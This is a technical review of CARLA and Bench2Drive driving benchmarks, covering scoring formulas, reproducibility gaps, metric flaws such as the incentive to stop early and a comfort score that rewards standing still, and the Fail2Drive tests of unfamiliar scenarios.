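Rᵢ is the percentage of the route that the car completed. Pᵢ starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a number below 1. pⱼ is the multiplier for infractions of type j, and nⱼ is the number of those infractions the car committed. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept the formula and the five multipliers from version 1 and added three penalties.

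| Infraction | Multiplier | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a blocked scenario | 0.70 | 2.0 |
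| Driving too slowly for the traffic, checked every quarter of the route | 0.70 at worst | 2.0 |

A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 23.5. Any distance it drives off the road does not count toward route completion.

The overall driving score is the plain average of the route scores, so multiplying a model's average route completion by its average penalty gives a different number. Suppose a model finishes one route with a penalty factor of 0.2 and gets stuck a tenth of the way along another, with no infractions. Its route scores are 20 and 10, which average 15, but multiplying its average completion of 55 by its average penalty of 0.6 gives 33.

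### Version 1 scores and the local substitutes

The best scores on version 1 rose from about 10 to between 70 and 80 in three years. Around April 2023, Jaeger and colleagues tried to reproduce the top four published results by submitting each team's released code.

| Model | Reported score | Score from the released code |
|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 76 | 34 |
| TCP | 70 | 48 |
| LAV | 62 | 25 |
| TransFuser | 61 | 55 |

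LAV's result is explained by its software running out of memory after route 53, after which the server gave it zero for the remaining routes without reporting an error. For Interfuser and TCP, the gaps were too large to be explained by chance. The released code contained the main ideas from the papers, so something the papers did not emphasise had probably produced much of the reported scores.

The Leaderboard was also too slow for everyday research. Submissions sometimes waited three weeks for a server and then took more than four days to run. Jaeger and colleagues could run a similar amount of simulation on their own computers in three to six hours. Version 1 also had no official validation routes, so researchers made their own from CARLA's public towns.

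Town05 Long, one of these substitutes, consists of ten routes of 1 to 2 km in Town 5. Longest6, the test that Aich and colleagues used, has 36 routes across Towns 1 to 6. Models may train in those towns, so the test does not show how they handle a new town. It also does not count stop-sign violations, which hid a serious fault in a model called Perception PlanT. The model had no way to represent a stop sign and ran 1.87 of them per kilometre. It scored 58 on Longest6 but 37 on routes in two withheld towns where stop signs counted.

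None of the substitute benchmarks reliably predicted the official score. Jaeger and colleagues entered two versions of their model, TransFuser++, that differed only in how they represented the planned path and speed. The versions scored 69 and 70 on Longest6 but 53 and 62 on the Leaderboard. The team could not find out why because the official routes were secret.

Researchers still use these tests. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) averages results from Town05 Long, Longest6 and two other sets of routes. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Longest6 v2, which keeps the 36 routes but uses the rules and traffic of Leaderboard version 2. Other cars drive at up to 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as before, so scores on the two versions of Longest6 are not comparable.

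### Steering toward the target point

Most of the leading version 1 models learned by behaviour cloning from fixed recordings, without the shifted images that NVIDIA had used to teach recovery. They usually stayed on course over routes of 1.5 km, even though compounding errors should have pushed them off the road. Jaeger and colleagues traced this to the target points, which lay in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

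The table shows results for two versions each of TransFuser and AIM, a simpler model that uses only a camera. One version was trained with target points and the other with only commands such as "turn right", as in the 2017 models. The last column gives the number of times per kilometre that the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane.

| Model and route information | Driving score | Route completed | Departures per km |
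|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, commands | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| TransFuser, commands and shifted images | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| TransFuser, target points | 39 | 84% | 0 |
| AIM, commands | 27 | 50% | 0.96 |
| AIM, target points | 26 | 86% | 0 |

With target points, neither model left its route. AIM drove much further, but its driving score did not improve, probably because the extra distance brought more infractions.

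The team forced cars out of their lanes to see how the models recovered. Models with target points planned a path straight toward the nearest one. If the point was close, this path brought the car back to the centre of the lane, while a model with only commands got stuck on the sidewalk. The expert always drove through the target points, so the models had learned to head for them whatever the road looked like. In effect, a steering error could grow for only about 30 metres before the next point corrected it.

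The same shortcut is dangerous when the next target point is far away or around a corner, because TransFuser and TCP then cut across the bend into the opposite lane. In one such case, TransFuser's internal map of the road was fairly accurate, but the network averaged its image features over the whole scene before planning and so lost the information about where things were. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a component that preserves positions, collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training data reduced them to 0.10.

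The team also found that the final model steered toward the same side as the target point 92% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the expert did so 93% of the time. The forced departures are more convincing, since they show what the model does when the target point and the road are in different directions.

The problem persisted in version 2, where target points can be 200 metres apart. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that TransFuser++ produced unusable paths when the target point was far away or behind the car. When the target point was in the next lane, the car swerved toward it regardless of traffic. The researchers blamed the network's design, which added the target point in a small final stage, after most of the scene processing. Moving it to an earlier stage raised the driving score on Longest6 v2 from 34 to 41. Also supplying the previous and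 following target points raised the score to 42, but that difference is within the variation between training runs. The new model strayed from its route more often because it no longer snapped back to the target points.

A model that depends on target points also needs an accurate map and the car's position. CARLA supplies exact lane centres, but a real car may not have them.

### Version 2 and its staged scenarios

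Many version 1 models avoided collisions by driving slowly. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) explains that pedestrians regularly crossed in front of the car at a constant speed, so a slow enough car would never hit them. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, add that the scenarios were simple and lacked variety. They also write that models could ignore stop signs, which was true of Longest6, but the official rules penalised running one.

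In August 2023, CARLA (2023) invited teams to enter version 2.0 of the Leaderboard, which penalises slow driving and has 38 or 39 types of staged scenario, depending on how researchers count them. In one, roadworks force the car into the oncoming lane. In another, the car must let an emergency vehicle approaching from behind on a highway pass.

The routes are also much longer. The 90 public training routes in Town 12 average 8.67 km and the 20 public validation routes in Town 13 average 12.39 km, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024). Each route contains about 100 scenarios. The official test uses secret routes in Town 14.

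Scores collapsed. In June 2024, MattRoweEAIF (2024), in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*, reported that the winning team on the SENSORS track, LLM4AD, had scored 6.9 out of 100. Zimmerlin and colleagues list the leading entries:

| Entry | Driving score | Route completed | Average penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | 6.9 | 18.1% | 0.42 |
| TransFuser++ | 5.6 | 11.8% | 0.47 |
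| Kyber-E2E | 3.5 | 8.5% | 0.50 |
| LRM | 1.2 | 9.6% | 0.31 |

The scores of identical entries could differ by more than a point, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The formula is also much harsher on long routes, so a score of 6.9 does not mean that the best driver of 2024 was ten times worse than the best of 2022.

### The same driver on different routes

Suppose a car commits an average of 0.5 infractions per kilometre, each independent of the others, and each multiplies its score by 0.6. If it drives d kilometres of a route of length L and then stops, its expected score is

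100 × (d/L) × e^(−0.2d)

The 0.2 is the infraction rate (0.5) multiplied by the share of the score that each infraction removes (0.4). On a 10 km route, the driver's expected score is 13.5 if it drives the whole way and 18.4 if it stops halfway. The same driver's expected score on a 150-metre route is 97. On any route longer than 5 km, it maximises its expected score by stopping at 5 km, because beyond that point the expected loss from new infractions outweighs the gain from extra distance.

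Infractions on the Leaderboard cluster around the staged scenarios, and one can lead to another, as when a car hits a vehicle while turning and a pedestrian then walks into the car. Counting scenarios is therefore more realistic than assuming a constant infraction rate. If a model hits a vehicle in one scenario out of ten and otherwise drives perfectly, it averages 96 on short routes with one scenario each. On a route with 100 scenarios, its expected score is 100 × 0.96^100, or 1.7.

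Real results follow a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues' model, TFv6, scores 95 on Bench2Drive's routes of about 150 metres, 62 on Longest6 v2 and 3.5 on the validation routes in Town 13. This model was not trained in Town 13, but a version trained there scored only 5.3.

### The incentive to stop early

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out how far a model should drive to get the highest score. They summarised its infractions in a single number, I, the factor by which its score shrinks per kilometre. If the model completes a fraction x of a route of length L, its score is roughly

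100 × x × I^(xL)

The driving score is highest after −1/ln(I) kilometres. The team estimated I at 0.43 for TransFuser++, so the model should stop after 1.18 km. On a route of about 10.3 km, only a model with an I above 0.907 would benefit from finishing. Because these figures were estimates, the team had TransFuser++ stop after 1.5 km. They measured the effect on the Town 13 validation routes.

| TransFuser++ | Route completed | Average penalty factor | Driving score |
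|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in all towns, drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained in all towns, stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Town 13 withheld, drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Town 13 withheld, stops early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Adding a rule that made the car stop early raised its driving score more than fivefold without improving its driving. None of the leading entries in 2024 completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them benefited from stopping early, whether or not their developers intended it. Their scores therefore depend on where each car stopped as well as how well it drove.

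The team proposed a normalised driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometre, so driving further at the same infraction rate always raises the score. Gerstenecker and colleagues used it to test PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. The planner slightly outscored the expert on Longest6 v2, by 74.7 to 73, but on the Town 13 routes its normalised score was 28.6, compared with the expert's 61.6. Better perception alone would therefore not be enough to solve version 2.

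### Version 2.1

In March 2025, CARLA changed the penalty formula to remove the incentive to stop early. The routes and scenarios stayed the same. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new formula:

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object. It is 0.4 for running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle or timing out in a scenario, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Slow driving adds at most 0.4 for each quarter of the route.

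The first infraction lowers the score about as much as before, but repeated infractions lower it far less. A single collision with a vehicle reduces the score to 59% of its previous value, compared with 60% under the old rules. Ten such collisions leave 12.5% of the score, compared with 0.6% under the old rules. For this reason, CARLA advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

Under the new rules, the driver in the earlier example can expect about 25.7 points for driving the full 10 km and 21.8 for stopping halfway, so continuing is the better choice. Stopping is still better if the car reaches the halfway point without an infraction, because it then scores 50 points, compared with an average of about 44 for driving on. To exploit this, a model would have to keep track of its own infractions.

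A paper's date does not show which formula it uses. *Safety2Drive* (2025) and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) use version 2.1. *SimLingo* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues and *BLUE* (2026) use the product from version 2.0. *LeAD* (2025), which is unrelated to *LEAD*, uses version 1 metrics but gives longer routes more weight in the average. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses the older multipliers. Bench2Drive started from the version 2.0 formula but later moved slow driving into a separate measure. The quickest way to identify the formula is to check the value for hitting a pedestrian, which is 0.5 in the product formula and 1.0 in version 2.1.

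### The Leaderboard in 2026

The Leaderboard officially still accepts entries. Version 2.1 is current, and CARLA also supports the older versions. CARLA runs submissions for free and normally limits each team to 20 a month. Its *Submitting an agent to the Leaderboard 2.1* explains how to upload a container through EvalAI, a website that hosts AI competitions. Teams must first reach a minimum score on a simple qualifying route.

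CARLA's *Submitting an agent to the Leaderboard 1.0* says that tracks on the server may close temporarily. CARLA stopped accepting version 1 entries during its 2023 challenge.

The official version 2.0 scores seem to have barely moved since 2024. In March 2026, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* still listed 6.8 as the highest score, about the same as the winning score two years earlier. Progress is clearer on public routes. On Longest6 v2, TFv6 scored 62, well above TransFuser++'s 23 and 11 points below the expert.

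## Bench2Drive from 2024

A researcher can tell from a score of 6.9 on the CARLA Leaderboard's long routes that a model fails often, but not which situations it can handle. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives each staged scenario its own short route. The benchmark, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, builds on version 2 of the Leaderboard and has become the most widely used closed-loop test of end-to-end driving models.

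### Short routes, five skills and shared training data

Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long. It tests 44 types of scenario, such as another car cutting in or an obstacle blocking the lane, with five routes for each type that differ in location and weather.

Short routes make the driving score less erratic than on the Leaderboard, where penalties multiply over about 10 km. On Bench2Drive, a collision with a vehicle takes 40 points off the score for one of 220 routes, which lowers the average by less than 0.2 points.

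Failures are also easier to interpret when each route has a single scenario. Jia and colleagues group the scenarios into five driving skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. This breakdown can separate models that look alike overall. *BLUE* lists similar driving scores for HiP-AD (87) and TransFuser++ (84), but HiP-AD succeeds on 84% of overtaking routes and TransFuser++ on 58%. On traffic signs, TransFuser++ leads by 82% to 72%. Some skills are tested on few routes. Nearly all the published scores for giving way are multiples of 10%, which suggests that only ten routes test it.

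Researchers who used Town05 Long or Longest6 usually recorded their own training data, so a higher score could come from a better model or from better data. To remove the ambiguity, Jia and colleagues released an official training set of 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips. The expert driver in the clips is Think2Drive, which has privileged information and was trained by reinforcement learning. The set had grown to 13,638 clips by July 2024, according to the project's code repository, Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2Drive*. The full set is about 4 terabytes, so the laboratory also offers a 1,000-clip version a tenth of that size.

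The shared set has not made comparisons as fair as Jia and colleagues hoped. Holtz and colleagues write in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) that its adoption is limited because it lacks language annotations and some sensor data. They also found unlabelled parked vehicles in every town except Towns 12 and 13. Many teams record their own data with a different expert, PDM-Lite. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on about 3 million frames of PDM-Lite's driving.

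PDM-Lite is a rule-based program with access to privileged information. It sets its speed according to the distance to the vehicle ahead, predicts where nearby road users will go, and brakes if their paths would cross its own. It scores about 97 on Bench2Drive, compared with 92 for Think2Drive, and is more consistent. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, ran both experts three times on a route that requires hard braking. PDM-Lite drove at identical speeds each time, while Think2Drive's speed at a given point typically varied by about 3 metres a second. A model that imitates Think2Drive may therefore be trained on different responses to the same situation.

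The choice of expert could explain part of the difference between published scores. In *BLUE*'s list, the eight models that learned from Think2Drive have a median driving score of 73, while the ten that learned from PDM-Lite have a median of 87. This comparison probably exaggerates the expert's effect, because the PDM-Lite models are mostly newer and some of them build on one another.

### Driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort

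Two of Bench2Drive's four main measures are the driving score and the success rate. The driving score follows the formula from version 2.0 of the Leaderboard, except in how it treats slow driving. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. If a car finishes a route but hits one vehicle, it gets a driving score of 60 for that route, and the route does not count as a success.

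Efficiency is the car's speed as a percentage of the speed of surrounding traffic, checked at several points along the route. A value of 200 means the car drove twice as fast as the traffic. Comfort is the share of one-second segments in which the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) all stay within set limits.

### The two scoring protocols

Bench2Drive's driving score at first penalised slow driving with a multiplier of 0.7. In August 2024 Thinklab-SJTU, the university laboratory that developed the benchmark, removed this penalty and added efficiency and comfort as separate measures. It also doubled the time limit from 2,000 to 4,000 simulation steps (from 100 to 200 seconds at CARLA's 20 steps a second). A car can now average less than 3 km/h on a 150-metre route and still finish in time.

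Wang and colleagues call the older rules the CARLA v2 protocol and the newer ones the Bench2Drive protocol. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the older rules and 73.86 under the newer ones. The table below compares published driving scores for five models, all taken from Wang and colleagues except ThinkTwice's newer score, which comes from the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard.

| Model | CARLA v2 protocol | Bench2Drive protocol | Difference |
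|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 2.93 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 | 7.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 7.97 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 8.09 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 22.56 |

The difference between scores under the older and newer rules ranges from 3 to 23 points, so adding a fixed amount can't convert one to the other. The ranking also changes, with ThinkTwice 13 points behind Hydra-MDP under the older rules and 2 points ahead under the newer ones. The rules may not account for all of the change, since Thinklab-SJTU also corrected the rear camera's settings in its test code for UniAD and VAD that August.

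### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows results under the newer rules. The TFv6 and PDM-Lite scores come from *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), for which Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues ran both on all 220 routes.

| System | First tested on Bench2Drive | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 2024 | 45.8 | 16% |
| DriveTransformer | 2025 | 63.5 | 35% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 2025 | 73.9 | 50% |
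| SimLingo | 2025 | 85.1 | 67% |
| TFv6 | 2025 | 94.5 | 86% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 2026 | 89.2 | 70% |
| BLUE | 2026 | 90.6 | 76% |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 2026 | 97.7 | 93% |
| PDM-Lite (privileged) | 2024 | 96.6 | 91% |

In 2024, UniAD, then one of the best-known end-to-end models, failed five in every six routes on Bench2Drive. AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion alone, scored only 18, although such networks have very low path errors on nuScenes recordings. In February 2025, Thinklab-SJTU called on researchers to stop reporting path error on nuScenes.

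Published comparisons do not always include the strongest model. In June 2026, AlignDrive led the public leaderboard with 89.07, but the leaderboard did not list TFv6, whose expert worked with information closer to what the model could see. *BLUE*, from the same month, calls its 90.58 a new state of the art, although TFv6's developers had reported 95 in 2025.

The highest score so far comes from a system that is only partly end-to-end. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added hand-designed driving skills to the AutoMoT model without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the scene to propose tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle, and the matching skill takes over part of the driving. In a merge, for instance, the skill can control the speed while AutoMoT steers. Adding the skills raised AutoMoT's driving score from 89.7 to 97.7, slightly above the 97.0 that the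 team lists for PDM-Lite.

Huang and colleagues used AI coding agents to improve the skills after drives on some of the 220 test routes. On the routes they left out, AutoMoT already scored 97.6 alone, and ROSE-Drive raised that only to 97.9, so nearly all of the gain came from routes the team had used in development. But the skills also worked on the 220 new routes in version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive, released in 2026, which has the same 44 scenario types. Before the team made any changes for this version, ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's score on it from 84.3 to 95.1.

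### Telling the best models apart

Small differences mean little when scores are this close to 100. Huang and colleagues list success rates of 92.73% for ROSE-Drive and 92.27% for PDM-Lite, which correspond to 204 and 203 of the 220 routes. The 0.7-point difference in their driving scores equals the penalty for about four collisions with vehicles.

Scores for the same model can vary by more than that. AutoMoT has a driving score of 87.3 in *BLUE*'s list and 89.7 in Huang and colleagues' own runs. SparseDriveV2's published score is 4 points higher than SimLingo's, but when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran both, SimLingo scored 87.7 and SparseDriveV2 scored 87.2. A 2-point lead between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one model drives better.

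New routes can also change how models rank. AutoMoT scores about 5 points higher than SimLingo and TransFuser++ on the original routes but 2 points lower than both on version 0.0.4. Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4* provides baseline models trained on the new version's data, so "Bench2Drive" in a paper may refer to either set of routes and either training set.

Many routes contribute little to a comparison of models. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports that baseline models nearly always pass some of the easier ones. Its team therefore picked the most challenging and representative route of each type to make a set of 44. Their own model succeeded on 72.7% of these routes and 73.3% of the full set. The team takes the similar rates as evidence that the smaller set is representative, but they also suggest that it is hardly more difficult, at least for that model. *BLUE* reports that turning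 SimLingo's language generation on or off made a clear difference on only 38% of routes, so a comparison of the two settings depends on about 84 routes.

The success rate leaves more room for improvement than the driving score. TFv6 is 5.5 points short of a perfect driving score but fails on 31 of the 220 routes. However, a 90% success rate on 220 routes has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points when used to estimate the success rate on similar routes.

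The routes are also public, unlike those on the official Leaderboard, so teams can tune their models to them. Thinklab-SJTU recommends comparing versions of a model during development on Dev10, a set of ten difficult and representative routes from the 220. This reduces the risk of tuning to the full test, but ten routes give only a rough result.

### When the controller replaces the model's steering

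*Comfortably Stuck* identifies problems that more routes would not solve. One is that Bench2Drive's default controller for models that output waypoints does not always follow the planned path.

The controller calculates two steering angles, one toward a point about 4 metres ahead on the model's path and one toward the route's target point. If the angle to the target point is smaller, or if the car is far off its intended course, the controller uses that angle and ignores the model's steering. This rule is meant to steady the car on straight roads and help it with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

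Suppose a model drifts and plans a path 10 degrees to the left, toward oncoming traffic, while the target point is only 2 degrees to the left. The controller steers by 2 degrees, which masks the mistake. But if the model plans the same path to avoid a parked van, the controller still steers by 2 degrees, and the car may hit the van.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues changed the controller so that it always used the model's steering. They tested UniAD and VAD on Dev10, along with a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers toward the target point. The table gives driving scores, with success rates in brackets. The last column also includes a correction to the target points.

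| Driver | Default controller | Model's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 (30%) | 19.76 (0%) | 26.06 (10%) |
| VAD | 52.37 (30%) | 52.49 (30%) | 59.32 (30%) |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 (20%) | – | – |

Under the default rules, UniAD and VAD, two of the field's best-known models, scored only 4 or 5 points higher than a program that could not see. They also seemed equally good, but UniAD's performance depended on the controller and VAD's did not. The team noticed that UniAD was good at detecting objects and predicting their movements, but its planning stage made little use of this information. Results from the same group's other 2026 paper fit this explanation. Replacing the planning stages of UniAD and VAD and retraining the models raised their driving scores by 28.5 and 32.7 points.

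A single route can change a Dev10 average by up to 10 points. UniAD's loss of 34 points must therefore come from at least four routes, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. VAD's later gain of 7 points could come from a single route.

The controller probably helped UniAD less than the Dev10 results suggest. With both corrections, UniAD's score on the ten routes is about half its default score. On all 220 routes, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report a corrected score of 37.6, about 8 points below the published 45.8. VAD's corrected score is 46.2, up from a published 42.4, which puts it ahead of UniAD. The published scores come from other runs, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

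The problem affects only models that pass their waypoints to the default controller. Of the eight systems in the study, only UniAD and VAD do this, so the scores of TFv6, SparseDriveV2, SimLingo and PDM-Lite do not depend on it. For other models, researchers need to check the released code. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend that the controller never replace a model's steering, and that teams with older results publish a corrected score beside the original.

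### Different target points in training and testing

UniAD and VAD also receive target points in testing that look very different from those in their training data. Both sets of points come from the same sort of route, a line with a point about every metre, but the software chooses which point to give the model differently in training and testing.

In the training data, the target point stays just ahead of the car, at a median distance of 4.94 metres and between 4.06 and 6.60 metres in 90% of frames. The test software removes most of the points from the line, then gives the model the next remaining one more than 4 metres away. As a result, the target can be far ahead and jump by tens of metres when the car passes a point. In testing, the median distance was 64.6 metres for UniAD and 16.6 metres for VAD. For UniAD, the point was behind the car in 13.7% of frames.

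This is a distribution shift that the test itself creates. It affects the instructions as well as the coordinates, because each instruction comes with a point. A model may receive "turn right" earlier than in training, begin to turn, and then receive "go straight" at the junction. The training data doesn't contain this combination, and a path between the two could be dangerous.

The corrected software keeps all the points and moves forward along the line until it finds one more than 4.06 metres away. The team took this distance from the training data before testing and did not adjust it to improve the scores. The median distance fell to about 6 metres for both models. The share of frames with the target behind the car also fell for UniAD, to 0.9%, but rose for VAD, from 0.6% to 12.7%. VAD's share rose because the car sometimes left the intended path and the route then ran behind it.

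UniAD's score rose by 6 points and VAD's by 7. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested this change only with the corrected controller, so its effect under the default controller is unknown. They also did not check how the other six systems' training data was collected, and some of them may have the same problem.

### A comfort score that rewards standing still

Bench2Drive took its comfort test from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recordings of human drivers. The test sets limits for six quantities: acceleration along and across the car's path, jerk along the path, total jerk, yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and yaw acceleration (how fast that rate changes). A one-second segment counts as comfortable only if all six stay within their limits in every frame.

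Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in Bench2Drive's version:

- nuPlan's limits for turning are in radians, but CARLA reports degrees. A limit of 1 radian a second, or 57 degrees a second, therefore becomes a limit of 1 degree a second, which a car exceeds on almost any bend.
- The code compares a smoothed yaw rate with the limit for yaw acceleration, which is a different quantity.
- It smooths the measurements over 7 frames, or about a third of a second. nuPlan uses 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk, so Bench2Drive leaves in more noise and measures more jerk than a passenger would feel.
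- It smooths each one-second segment separately, which distorts the values at the edges.
- It assumes 10 frames a second, although CARLA records 20.

The team says that the last error doubles the measured jerk. By itself, that error should halve it, because the change in acceleration is divided by 0.1 seconds instead of 0.05. The other errors are enough to explain why ordinary driving fails the test.

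A stationary car, however, stays within every comfort limit. If a car fails the test throughout 20 seconds of driving and then gets stuck for a minute, 60 of its 80 segments count as comfortable and it scores 75%. On one of SimLingo's routes, the cumulative score rose only while the car stood still, and even a slight movement counted as uncomfortable.

Fixing the code is not enough, because a stopped car still gains a comfortable segment every second. The team's replacement smooths the whole drive at once and then divides the route into 100 equal parts, each 1 to 2 metres long. A part is comfortable if the car stays within all the limits while crossing it, so waiting at a light adds nothing. Every part that a car drives counts equally in the final average, so a car that gets stuck early earns less credit than one that finishes.

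The table shows the results for all eight systems. The first correction column gives the score with the code fixed, and the second gives the score with the route also divided by distance.

| System | Time stationary | Original comfort | Code fixed | Divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46 | 57 | 37 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39 | 79 | 73 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 32 | 37 | 26 |
| CaRL | 25% | 23 | 61 | 72 |
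| Orion | 23% | 15 | 70 | 76 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 23 | 33 | 36 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 20 | 26 | 29 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 8 | 24 | 50 |

The original score nearly equals the share of time spent stationary, with a correlation of 0.97. Fixing the code reduces the correlation to 0.66, and dividing by distance reduces it to 0.06. The team points out that the last figure shows only that the correction works as designed. It does not prove that the new measure reflects passenger comfort.

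As a separate check, they compared comfort with efficiency, since faster driving should usually be rougher. The correlation was −0.69 under the new measure. It was −0.41 under the original one and could easily have been due to chance.

The correction also weakens the apparent evidence that good driving requires harsh braking and steering. With the original measure, driving scores and comfort had a correlation of −0.73, but poor models get stuck more often, which lowered their driving scores and raised their comfort scores. With the new measure, the correlation is −0.42, and it disappears when the team compares systems at the same efficiency. CaRL, a privileged planner trained by reinforcement learning, was the most comfortable for its speed, even though its training did not reward comfort.

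Eight systems are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off between comfort and driving score, because a correlation of 0.06 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. The new measure may also be biased against slow cars. A car crosses a 1.5-metre part in three frames at 10 metres a second but takes 30 frames at 1 metre a second, so the slower car has more chances to exceed a limit.

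Teams that kept a frame-by-frame record of each car's movement can calculate the new comfort score without rerunning the simulator. The steering and target-point corrections require new runs because they change how the car drives.

As of early December 2026, Thinklab-SJTU does not appear to have replied publicly to *Comfortably Stuck*, though it corrected several errors that users reported in 2024. The group behind the criticism left comfort out of its Bench2Drive results in October 2026. In November, *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still reported comfort using the official code.

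## Unfamiliar situations in CARLA, tested in 2026

Most CARLA tests use the same types of scenario and the same few objects as the training data. Bench2Drive varies the place and the weather, but its construction sites always have the same kind of warning sign and cones. A model can score well by recognising that arrangement, without having learned to avoid solid objects in general. The 2017 CARLA benchmark withheld a town from training, but the tasks it tested there were familiar.

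### Memorised patterns in PlanT 2.0

This kind of memorisation is easy to study in PlanT 2.0, the planner that receives exact object positions instead of camera images, because a researcher can move or delete one object in its input and see how the planned path changes. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this in 2025 with a construction site that blocked the car's lane. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, PlanT still planned to swerve as if the site were straight ahead. When they left the large warning sign in the lane but deleted the cones behind it, PlanT did not react.

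PlanT had also learned the wrong signal for when to pass an obstacle. In scenes where oncoming traffic left no room to pass, the team turned the car by hand. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, PlanT's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. PDM-Lite, the expert that generated the training data, starts to turn only when the road is clear, so a turned car in that data nearly always meant a clear road.

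### Pairs of routes that differ in one thing

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduced 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13 to measure how much such habits matter when a model drives. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road and traffic, but one is a standard CARLA route and the other has one change, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. If a model usually passes the first and fails the second, the change is the likely reason. If the two sets of routes were unrelated, the failures might instead come from sharper bends or heavier traffic in one set.

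The changes form 17 new scenario classes. The rules forbid training on the new scenes or objects but allow general pretraining on internet images.

Each result is an average over three runs, because CARLA runs are not exactly repeatable. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scene five times with the same traffic seed. The runs were identical until a collision, then had two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

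Fail2Drive reports the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), and combines them in their harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate lies closer to the lower of the two, and it is zero if a model never succeeds. On the altered routes, SimLingo has a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2.

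### How far the scores fell

| Model | Driving score, Bench2Drive | Driving score, unaltered routes | Success, unaltered routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 24.7 | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 47.5 | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
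| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 92.4 | 87.8 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
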